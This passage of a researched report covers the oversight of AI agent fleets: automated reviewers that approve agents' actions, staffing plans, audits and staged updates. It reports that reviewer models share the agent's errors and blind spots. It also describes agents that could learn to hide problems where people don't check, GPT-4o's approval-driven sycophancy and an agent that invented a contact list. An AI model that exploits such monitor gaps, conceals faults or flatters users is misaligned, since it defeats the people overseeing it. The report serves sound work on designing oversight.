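Users also chose their own mode, and those doing sensitive work may have preferred manual approval, which would give manual sessions more chances to damage something important. But auto-mode sessions may have been longer, with more chances for harm in each. Manual mode didn't always mean that someone checked, since about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. The comparison shows that flagged manual sessions were worse, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

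### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It needs approval to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes a second Codex agent that decides on these requests instead of the user.

This reviewer reads a condensed record of the session, including the agent's visible updates and command results but not its hidden reasoning. It has more context than Anthropic's reviewer, but it also reads the agent's own account of events. It can look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

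When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by another route. It has to find a safer approach or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve a refused action for one retry. The reviewer checks it again and may still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

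*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to an automatic reviewer, which approved 713. The agent found a safer way to proceed after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, it would have asked the user 720 times.

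The reviewer approves 99% of requests and Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, but neither rate measures how well they catch dangerous requests. In a separate test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. However, it never checks actions inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

### Fewer and harder cases

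People who supervise agents through such a reviewer get very different work. In the three requests left for them in OpenAI's example, the software refused and the agent found no safer way forward. Each will probably take longer to answer than a routine prompt, and the person answering it will not have followed the session.

Dangerous requests also become less rare among those that people see. If 10,000 actions include 10 dangerous ones, a reviewer with the error rates that Anthropic measured would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person checking those 48 would see one dangerous action in every six, compared with one in 1,000 before. The higher rate may help people catch dangerous actions, as in Wolfe's search experiment. The other two dangerous actions would run without anyone looking, so they would be silent failures.

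Supervisors also get less practice. Someone who sees three requests in 10,000 actions has few chances to learn what normal work looks like, and may find it harder to recognise when something is wrong. This worry is reasonable, but the size of the effect is unknown, and supervisors who click through hundreds of prompts without reading them don't get much practice either.

### When the agent and its reviewer make the same mistake

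A reviewer built on a similar model may find the agent's mistakes convincing, partly because of how developers arrange the review. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions and code. The models tended to rate the same action as safer when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when it appeared in a new conversation. Simply telling a model that it had written something made little difference.

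In one test, a model rated working code above faulty code about 99% of the time when it rated them in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. Auto mode and Auto-review both give the decision to a separate model call, which should avoid much of this bias even if the underlying models are alike.

A separate call doesn't help if both models have learned the same wrong thing. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Other things being equal, two models from the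 same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Using a reviewer from another company would therefore probably reduce shared errors only a little.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because even dissimilar models can choose the same tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares raw agreement with how attractive each wrong answer is. Shared wrong answers do the same harm to a fleet whatever their cause.

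Models also overrate models similar to themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that all nine models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. It also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Adding reviewers and taking a vote may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a team could instead let any one reviewer block an action. But if 15 reviewers each wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they would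 wrongly block nearly 6%.

Exam questions are only a rough guide to reviewing, because an agent and its reviewer have different tasks and information. Anthropic's 52 real cases are a better guide, because Claude agents attempted those actions. The reviewer missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its study of 1,053 testers. The difference could be because the agent and the reviewer make the same mistakes, or because the two sets of actions were different.

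In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without meaning to let it overwrite the history of those changes. An agent that does so has probably misread the request in the same way as the reviewer that allows it. The 17% may also be too low, because the cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

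The main reply to this worry is that people already miss most planted dangers. The testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of them, so the reviewer would do worse only if shared mistakes were more than about five times as common as in the 52 cases. This argument is strong for users who approve prompts without reading them, but much weaker for careful users. Anthropic itself calls the change "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

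The reviewer may also repeat its mistakes more than people do. One tired developer may miss a dangerous command that a colleague would catch. But if the reviewer misreads a common phrase as permission, it may do so in every session where the phrase comes up.

Ordinary programs can catch some of what both models miss. Before a command that would discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code checks whether there is any unsaved work and passes the result to the reviewer. Rules that forbid specific actions apply in every mode, whatever the reviewer concludes. These checks don't depend on a model's judgment, but someone has to foresee the danger and write the rule.

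## How one correction changes every agent

Fleet-DAgger pools operators' corrections to retrain the policy that all the robots share. Hoque and colleagues tested this loop mainly in simulation, but in 2026 three studies involving the Chinese robot maker AgiBot ran it on fleets of real two-armed robots. The robots upload their runs to a central server, which sends them each new policy.

### Learning within minutes of a mistake

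*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Scalable Online Post-training, a distributed training system. Ten robots shared one policy. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. People stepped in when something went wrong. Each robot uploads its recording of a run when the run ends. A new policy reaches the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, but they switch to it only between runs, so no recording mixes two policies.

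The training program gives every task equal weight, however many runs it has produced. Within a task, it divides the training between new runs and older demonstrations:

share of new data = exp(α × L_new) / (exp(α × L_new) + exp(L_old))

L_new and L_old are the policy's recent average training errors on new and old data, and α is a number above 1 that favours new data. If α were 2 and the errors were 0.4 on new data and 0.2 on old, about 65% of the task's training examples would be new. The program keeps this share between 20% and 80%, so the first few new runs are very influential. If a task has only ten new runs of similar length, each one supplies at least 2% of the task's training examples, whether or not the operator handled it well.

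After three hours, the robots succeeded in 94% to 98% of trials, depending on the kind of task. Correcting the robots' mistakes improved their performance more than extra demonstrations did. In a separate test, 80 more hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%.

Larger fleets learned faster. On the grocery tasks, one robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success and four robots took 72. But the four robots ran for 287 minutes in total, about 65% more than the single robot. If each robot needs the same amount of attention per minute, the larger fleet also takes more of people's time to reach 80% success.

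In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 robots on eight tasks. Four were grocery tasks, and the other four, such as brewing tea and packing shoes, took three to five minutes each. Their system uses reinforcement learning, which learns from whether a run succeeded, so the system can use failed runs as well as successful runs and human corrections.

A model called a critic rates each action, much like Q in ThriftyDAgger, and training moves the policy towards actions with higher ratings. To rate an action, the critic needs to know how promising the resulting situation is. Suppose the fleet has recorded ten actions in that situation, eight with a rating of 0.2 and two with a rating of 0.9. The average is 0.34, which hides the fact that a good option exists. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the whole range of ratings and take a high percentile, τ. During live training,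 within fixed limits, it is:

τ = 0.9 − 0.3 × H

H measures how scattered the ratings are, from 0 if they are all the same to 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole scale. In this example H is about 0.09, so τ is about 0.87 and the situation gets a value of 0.9. If the ratings were more scattered, τ would fall towards 0.6 and the estimate would be more cautious.

The final policy's 95% average combines success rates on the grocery tasks with step-by-step scores on the longer ones. Evaluators scored each step of the longer tasks, giving half marks for a minor flaw or a single retry, and the average was 91%. A robot can score high this way and still often fail to finish a task cleanly. If each step independently had a 91% chance of success, a robot would complete every step of a six-step task only 57% of the time.

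Much of the improvement also came before the live run. The starting policy averaged 76%, and training on existing recordings raised that to 88%. Four hours of live learning added the last 7 percentage points.

### Using failures to choose which successes to copy

Both of these systems need operators who can take over. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues tried to improve a policy without any new corrections, an approach they call Collective Experience Learning. People had already trained the starting policy with demonstrations and corrections. From then on, the robots learned from their own runs:

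1. The robots attempt the task, and an operator labels each run a success or a failure.
2. Successful runs go into a shared collection. The program never copies actions from failed runs.
3. For each failure, the program takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end.
4. It searches the successful runs of every robot for the stretches that look most like this clip. It usually picks the ten closest and adds a second on either side.
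5. It trains the policy to imitate the successful runs, with extra practice on the selected stretches.

Suppose a robot fumbles a charging cable while packing a phone box. The program finds successful runs in which other robots were in nearly the same position, and the policy gets more examples of what those robots did next.

The amount of practice depends on a priority for each one-second block of actions. The program updates it after each search:

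new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the block inside a selected stretch

A block that lies half inside a selected stretch gains 0.5. If later searches don't select it again, it loses about half of that gain after five or six updates. Mistakes that keep happening therefore get the most practice.

Packing a phone has ten steps and takes two to three minutes. Training with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. With 16 robots, it reached 86.7%. When Yu and colleagues copied successful runs at random instead of selecting them, the success rate fell to 64.2%, well below that of the starting policy.

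The method can also do harm in a small fleet: with eight robots, the policies for packing phones and assembling stools became worse than the ones they started from. Yu and colleagues suggest that eight robots may not produce enough varied successes to match the failures. Each robot collected data for the same length of time whatever the fleet's size, so 96 robots had about six times as much collection time as 16. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from more robots and how much from more data.

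### Whether people had less to do

A better policy should need less help, but the main results of these studies are about the robots' performance.

| | *SOP* | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fleet | 10 robots | 16 robots | 96 robots |
| New training data | Robots' runs and human corrections | Successful and failed runs, human corrections | Successful runs, selected using failures |
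| Work left for people | Stepping in, resetting scenes | Stepping in, judging outcomes | Labelling outcomes, resetting scenes, watching for safety |
| Main result | 94% to 98% success | 95% average, from two kinds of score | 79.2% to 98.3% on phone packing |
| Fall in human effort | Not among the main results | Not measured | No new corrections, but no total of staff hours in the main results |

SOP roughly doubled the number of attempts the robots finished per hour, not counting the time people spent resetting the scene. Wang and colleagues' live run produced about 60 robot-hours of data. It built on 337 hours of human demonstrations and another 188 hours in which people explored ways the robots could fail.

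Collective Experience Learning removes the most skilled part of the work, steering the robot, but the remaining work grows with the fleet. In one working day of about seven hours, the 96 robots completed 9,834 runs, or 24 a minute, and people had to label the outcomes and reset the scenes. If that took 30 seconds per run, it would keep about 12 people constantly busy.

The idle time suggests that these jobs held the robots up. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were running at any moment. Faults account for only about one of the other 31, so most were between runs, presumably waiting for someone to start or finish resetting the scene.

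### How mistakes get into the pool

The data can be wrong because people make mistakes. Six people who steered the robots by hand succeeded in only 75% of their phone-packing trials. Yu and colleagues therefore kept corrections only from successful runs when they trained their starting policies. They also dropped the first moments after each takeover, when people tend to hesitate or jerk the controls.

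Another of their filters excludes the examples with the largest training errors in each batch. This can remove clumsy corrections, but also good ones that differ sharply from what the policy would have done. They acknowledge that a large error doesn't prove the person was wrong.

An operator can also add a mistake to the pool by failing to notice a robot's bad movement. SOP uploads the robots' own runs along with the corrections, so the policy may learn to repeat the movement.

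In Collective Experience Learning, the labels carry this risk. Suppose the robots complete 1,000 runs, 200 of them fail, and the operator wrongly labels 5% of the failures as successes. The collection has 810 runs, and 10 of them (1.2%) are failures. Scattered errors at that rate may do little harm. But if operators always miss the same fault, such as a lid that isn't quite closed, the fleet gets repeated examples of it, and the program never searches for a better way to close the lid.

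Even sound corrections can make a policy worse. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, training on human corrections lowered the tea-making score from 64% to 60%, possibly because operators corrected the robots in inconsistent ways. Updating the fleet more often can also lower performance. In Yu and colleagues' test with 16 robots, sending out a new policy every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success, while doing so every 100 steps gave 75.0%.

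### Trying an update on a few agents first

A fault in a shared update affects every agent that uses it, while an ordinary fault in one robot affects only that robot's work. Even a rare fault in an update can therefore happen every day. Suppose an update causes a fault in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. If 400 agents each do 20 tasks a day, they will produce an average of 8 faults a day across 8,000 tasks.

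A staged release tries the update on a few agents before the rest get it. The chance of seeing at least one fault in n tasks is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance of a fault in each task. A trial on 20 agents covers 400 tasks a day, so the chance of seeing the fault on the first day is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 tasks, or 7.5 days. A day without faults is therefore weak evidence that the update is safe.

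The first fault appears after 1,000 tasks on average, with or without a trial. The whole fleet completes that many in 3 hours, while the trial group takes 2.5 days. The trial reduces the number of faults that follow the first. If people need a day to investigate and restore the old version, the whole fleet will produce about 8 more faults in that time, while the trial group will probably produce none.

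Waiting delays fixes too. Suppose the same update also fixes an old fault that affects 2 in 1,000 tasks. During a trial of 7.5 days, the 380 agents still on the old version will do 57,000 tasks and repeat the old fault about 114 times. A long trial makes sense if the new fault could be much more serious than the old one, but it may do more harm than good if both are minor.

The calculation also assumes that someone recognises the first fault. If people notice only half of the faults, the trial takes twice as long. The trial takes far longer if the update makes an existing problem slightly more common. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 5 to 6 faults per 1,000 tasks would require about 41,000 tasks, even if the old rate were known exactly, and twenty agents would need more than 100 days to complete them.

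Continuous learning leaves no time for such trials. Wang and colleagues send a new policy to all 16 robots every 50 training steps, and it typically arrives in 38 seconds. Updating robots without trials may be acceptable in a supervised laboratory, though the researchers note that their method doesn't explicitly account for safety. A company could instead let a training fleet learn quickly, then freeze one version and test it before customers' robots use it. Yu and colleagues' 120 final trials can reasonably test whether a policy usually works, but they would have only an 11% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1 task in 1,000.

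### Waymo's school-bus recall

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes Waymo software that could drive a car past a stopped school bus. The recall covers the fifth-generation software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, which suggests that an update introduced the fault.

Austin's school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. According to The Robot Report, the district wrote that five happened after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem. NHTSA had opened an inquiry on 17 October, according to the NTSB. After the district's letter, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed an appropriate fix and planned to file a recall.

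Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announces a voluntary recall in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), saying that high safety standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better." All 3,067 cars had received the new software by 17 November, before the announcement, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

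A small trial could easily have missed this fault. If all 19 violations came from the August release, and Waymo had tried that release on one in twenty of its Austin cars, it could have expected about one violation in the trial group over the same period, with a nearly 40% chance of seeing none. During the summer holidays, the trial cars would have encountered few school buses.

The update also didn't end the violations. The NTSB is investigating further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026. In the first, an operator gave a wrong answer about a bus's signals. New driving software can't prevent that kind of mistake unless it also changes the questions sent to operators or how much the car relies on their answers.

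Other Waymo recalls show how completely a fleet can share a defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It covers 1,212 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns driving at speed through construction zones on freeways. A human driver who misjudges a flood puts only one car at risk, but retraining that driver also improves only one car, whereas Waymo can correct thousands at once.

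### A faulty update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Among other changes, it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. It concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

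OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the full release. They seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The staged-release calculation applies only to faults that someone is counting as faults. A longer trial with the same measurements might have made this update look even better, because people often enjoy flattery.

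OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, which it could do within hours. Restoring the old version then took about a day.

### Parameters, instructions and permission rules

As that episode shows, a developer can change many AI agents without retraining them. These changes differ in how broadly they apply and how easily people can check them.

Updating a model's parameters (its weights) affects everyone who uses that version. Nobody can tell from reading the new parameters how the model's behaviour will change, so developers have to test it. They can undo the update by restoring the old version, if they have kept it.

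Shared instructions and memory are usually text, so a person can read a change before agents use it. But a wrong note spreads as quickly as a useful correction. If one agent records that an old folder is safe to delete, others may delete it even after someone has put new work there, and removing the note won't bring back the files. Agents may also ignore or misread an instruction, so a change that looks right still needs testing.

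A standing permission rule changes what an agent can do without asking, even though the model and its instructions stay the same. When a user clicks "don't ask again", one decision covers every later command of that kind. If five agents each run 50 such commands a day, the user has approved 250 commands a day in advance.

About half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written rules, and many of those rules are very broad. In June 2026, Anthropic said that 5% allowed any shell command, meaning any text command that controls the computer. Another 43% had a rule that allows any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere or run other commands.

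It isn't clear whether those two percentages refer to all active users or only to those who had written a rule. Nearly half of active users had given their agents almost unlimited permission on the first reading, and about a quarter on the second. Both figures are high, and Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

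A narrow rule that allows one project's test command removes many needless prompts and adds little risk, but a broad rule that allows all of Python also removes the prompts for dangerous actions. The broad rules that auto mode suspends stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

An organisation can also change permissions for everyone at once. Garner Health used a central setting to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. This protects people who would have chosen something riskier, but one badly chosen setting would also affect the whole company.

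### When careless approvals become training data

Approvals might also change the model. Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless supervision could train agents to be harder to supervise. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object. A tired person may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. People then look less closely, and the next round of approvals is even less reliable.

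This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval and what people approve differs from what is correct. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent that can predict what people won't check could hide problems there. They present the loop as a risk and don't measure how often it occurs.

The GPT-4o update is good evidence that approval can be a poor training signal, even when people pay attention. OpenAI rewarded the model partly for users' approval, and it became more eager to please. But those users were rating chatbot replies, and many may have read them carefully and liked them, so the case doesn't show that hurried approvals of agents' actions have had the same effect.

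In robotics, human judgments already determine what a fleet copies, as with the success labels in Collective Experience Learning. Operators label a task after it is finished, when they can usually see the result. A person who approves a command has to predict what it will do, so the approval is weaker evidence that the action was right.

The Claude Code figures suggest that a model could learn little about danger from permission prompts. Suppose a developer rewarded an agent for every approved command and penalised it for every rejected one. At the usual rate of 3%, users would reject about 300 of 10,000 commands. If 10 of the 10,000 were dangerous and users caught them as often as Anthropic's paid testers did, only one or two of the 300 rejected commands would be dangerous. The agent would be rewarded for the other eight or nine dangerous commands.

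This case is hypothetical. Some users let Anthropic use their data for training, but that doesn't mean Anthropic treats each approval as a sign of success. A developer could use the same records more carefully, for example by giving more weight to rejections with a written reason or by ignoring approvals that took less than a second.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of quality before using them in training. A developer could have experts review a random sample of approved actions, or use the planted errors described earlier. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. This could be an early sign of the loop, though reports might also get shorter because users asked for it.

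## Planning human oversight for a large group of agents

Suppose a company runs 400 coding agents through an eight-hour working day. Each asks for help once an hour on average, and an operator takes 3 minutes to answer. These numbers are hypothetical, but we can use them to work out how many people the company needs and which assumptions matter most.

### A staffing plan for 400 agents

The agents send 400 requests an hour, which take 20 hours of human time to answer. Twenty operators could keep up only if they worked without a break. If the company wants operators busy 70% of the time, it needs 20 / 0.7, or 29 operators after rounding up. Each would answer about 110 requests a day.

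Now suppose software settles 90% of the requests. The 40 an hour that remain are harder and take 9 minutes each, so they need 6 hours of human time every hour. At 70% utilisation that takes 9 operators, each answering about 36 requests a day. The formula is the same in both cases:

operators = agents × requests per agent per hour × share left for people × hours per request / utilisation

Both teams are equally busy, but each person in the smaller one makes a third as many decisions. When an operator gets 110 requests a day, more than half come after the fiftieth, and by that point Anthropic's testers were missing nearly all the dangerous commands. An operator with 36 requests never reaches the fiftieth, but the testers also missed most dangerous commands early in a session, so reducing the number of requests would not be enough to make approvals reliable.

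On an ordinary day, agents would wait about 35 seconds on average if nine people shared a queue. A small team copes less well with absences than a large one. If two of the nine are ill, the other seven are busy 86% of the time, compared with 74% for a team of 29 that loses two people. To keep nine desks staffed day and night, the company would need about 38 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays.

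### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the plan with nine operators.

| Change | Operators needed |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Agents ask twice as often | 18 |
| Each remaining request takes 18 minutes | 18 |
| Software settles 80% of requests | 18 |
| Software settles 95% of requests | 5 |
| Operators are busy 50% of the time | 12 |
| Operators are busy 85% of the time | 8 |

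The team would have to double if the share of requests that software settles fell by only 10 percentage points, from 90% to 80%, because that would double the share left for people. The request rate or the handling time would have to double to have the same effect. The company would need one more operator if requests were 10% more frequent than planned or took 10% longer to handle, but eight more if software settled 81% of requests instead of 90%.

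The company should therefore measure that share carefully, and again whenever it updates the agents or the software that reviews them. A high share is not in itself a good sign, because software that approved every request would settle 100% of them without any operators.

The company would still need fewer people than it did without the software unless the remaining requests took 30 minutes or more each to handle.

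### When a quarter of the agents ask at once

Suppose a faulty update stops 100 agents at once, and the software can't resolve the problem. At 9 minutes each, their requests add 15 hours of work. If other requests keep coming at the usual rate, the nine operators have a combined 3 hours to spare each hour, so they need 5 hours to clear the backlog. The team of 29 would have 9 hours to spare each hour and would clear it in an hour and 40 minutes.

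Software that takes over routine requests therefore removes the people who would have been free to help in an emergency. To clear the backlog within an hour, the company would need 21 people at work, 12 more than it planned for. It could keep the extra 12 on call, perhaps by training developers who normally do other work. It should also group matching requests before anyone answers them.

### Capping requests and slowing agents

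The company could limit each operator to 40 requests a day. Nine operators could then answer 360, compared with the 320 in the plan, and would reach the limit if software settled less than about 89% of requests. A limit also requires a rule for handling the requests above it, or they will go unanswered.

The framework in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, suggests that a company set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and each period. When requests exceed that load, the system has to slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

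A cap on the number of requests doesn't stop each request from getting bigger. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expects this problem at patent offices, where a limit on how many applications each person can file would give applicants who use AI a reason to put more into each one. An agent with a limited number of questions might likewise pack ten decisions into one question.

Naito would cap the total time that people spend reviewing, so a long request uses more of the allowance. To set the cap, an organisation would compare daily workloads with records of missed faults, wrong approvals and decisions later reversed, then stay below the workload at which errors start to rise. Naito also cites evidence that when promotions gave patent examiners fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

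The company can also reduce the number of requests at the source. Backpressure is an engineering term for a rule that slows whatever is filling a queue when the queue gets too long. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, applies this to coding agents and argues that developers should run only as many as they can properly review, which for most people is a low single-digit number. Osmani gives self-contained tasks to background agents but doesn't work on several hard problems in parallel, because most of the work on those is the developer's own judgement.

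In the staffing plan, nine operators at 70% utilisation can handle 42 requests an hour. If the agents started sending requests twice as often, the operators would receive 80 an hour. The company would have to cut the number of running agents from 400 to 210 until it found the cause or added staff.

Pausing agents can lose more working time than it saves. In the burst of 100 requests, if the other 300 agents keep running, the stopped agents lose a total of about 250 hours. If the company paused those 300 as well, the operators could clear the backlog in an hour and 40 minutes, but the fleet would lose about 580 hours. A full pause makes sense if the waiting agents are doing harm, as stuck robotaxis can, or if the running agents might have the same fault. Otherwise the company would do better to pause only the low-priority work.

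### What agents do while they wait

An agent that stops to wait for an answer has to stop at a point where waiting does no harm. One that is halfway through moving a database needs to finish the step or undo it first, because customers might otherwise find half their records missing. An agent about to send a payment can hold it and let the request expire, and one about to change shared code can save its work separately and start another task.

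Operators also need the power to act on what they find. Reid and colleagues say reviewers should be able to stop an agent, take away its access to tools, undo actions that are not yet final, or switch to manual operation.

Stopping an agent may not stop the others it has started, which can then keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues suggest passing the stop signal to those agents and any they have started in turn, giving each one a time limit, and capping how many can run at once. The cap also limits how many operators are needed. If each of the 400 agents started one helper that asked for help equally often, the company would need 18 operators instead of 9.

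### Planting errors to test the operators

The plan so far covers how quickly operators answer, but not how often they are right. The company can estimate their accuracy by planting errors, which must be fakes that do nothing if someone approves them.

If each of the nine operators gets one planted error a day, the team sees 180 over 20 working days. If it catches half of them, its true catch rate is probably between 43% and 57%, which is precise enough to show a large change from one month to the next. But each operator sees only 20, and one who catches ten could have a true rate between about 30% and 70%.

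Reid and colleagues suggest using past mistakes and near misses as well as invented ones. Reviewers first work out the right answer to an old case without time pressure, and the company then checks whether operators reach it under a normal workload. The difference shows how many more faults operators miss because of the workload. Old cases are also likely to be harder to spot than an obviously dangerous command, so the results should better reflect how operators handle real faults.

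Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance. Managers could use the results in performance reviews, and people may then work to improve their scores and neglect the rest of the job. Reporting only the team's result would reduce this risk. It would also lose little useful information, because 20 tests are too few to judge one person fairly.

### Auditing agents that never asked

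Planted errors test only the requests that reach a person, so silent failures need a separate audit.

Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen finished runs from agents that never asked for help, and find no faults. If 1% of such runs were faulty, the chance of picking 300 good ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate among such runs is below about 1%. For fault-free samples of other sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs checked.

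A fault rate just under 1% could still mean a lot of damage. If the agents finish 5,000 runs a day without asking for help, nearly 50 of those could be faulty. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the auditors would have to check 3,000 runs and find no faults. At 15 minutes per run, checking 300 runs takes 75 hours, about half of one person's working month, and checking 3,000 takes 750 hours. It makes sense to sample more heavily from work where a fault would do more damage.

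The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every fault. If the auditor notices only half of them, 300 clean runs put the upper limit on the fault rate at about 2%. An auditor who looked only at results would also have passed the fruit-fly shortcut that Passi and Singh describe. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summary of its work against the raw log of its actions.

Faults that spread between agents make a random sample less informative. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list was real. The agents spent four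 days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. One false statement affected all four agents, so faults of this kind come in clusters, and a sample of 300 runs could easily miss a cluster altogether.

The company should start a new sample after each update, because clean runs from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. It would try the update on a few agents first for the same reason. It also needs a separate sample of the requests that software settled, because no person sees those either. The plan has about 2,880 of these requests a day. If checking one request takes 5 minutes, checking a monthly sample of 300 takes 25 hours. Together, the planted errors and both audits raise the number of operators from nine to ten.

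### What the Australian framework recommends

Most of the controls above appear in the framework that Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published in August 2026. It has a section on "oversight saturation", which happens when agents act faster than people can review their work. Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on unnoticed long before any failure gets through, so they recommend tracking how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how often reviewers overrule the agent.

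The framework lets automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo. People review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect, and any that affect people outside the organisation. Under the framework, reviewers should have tools to search and summarise agents' logs.

It also suggests that people keep making some decisions that software could make, so that they stay skilled. In the staffing plan, each operator could spend 15 minutes a day answering five routine requests. The company could then compare those answers with the software's.

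Under the framework, each organisation chooses among these controls according to cost and risk. They suit a company that controls all its own agents. Once those agents deal with another company's agents, neither company can inspect or stop the whole system, and both depend on what they have agreed in advance.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does impose duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count, while one that writes ordinary software probably wouldn't. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks and its level of autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

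- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- step in, or stop the system in a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, asylum and border control. If the company in the staffing plan applied the same rule to all 40 requests an hour, it would need 18 operators instead of nine. If it applied the rule only to the riskiest tenth, it would need ten.

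According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must also keep each system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would help with random audits.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The rules for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed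 them, according to the National Law Review.

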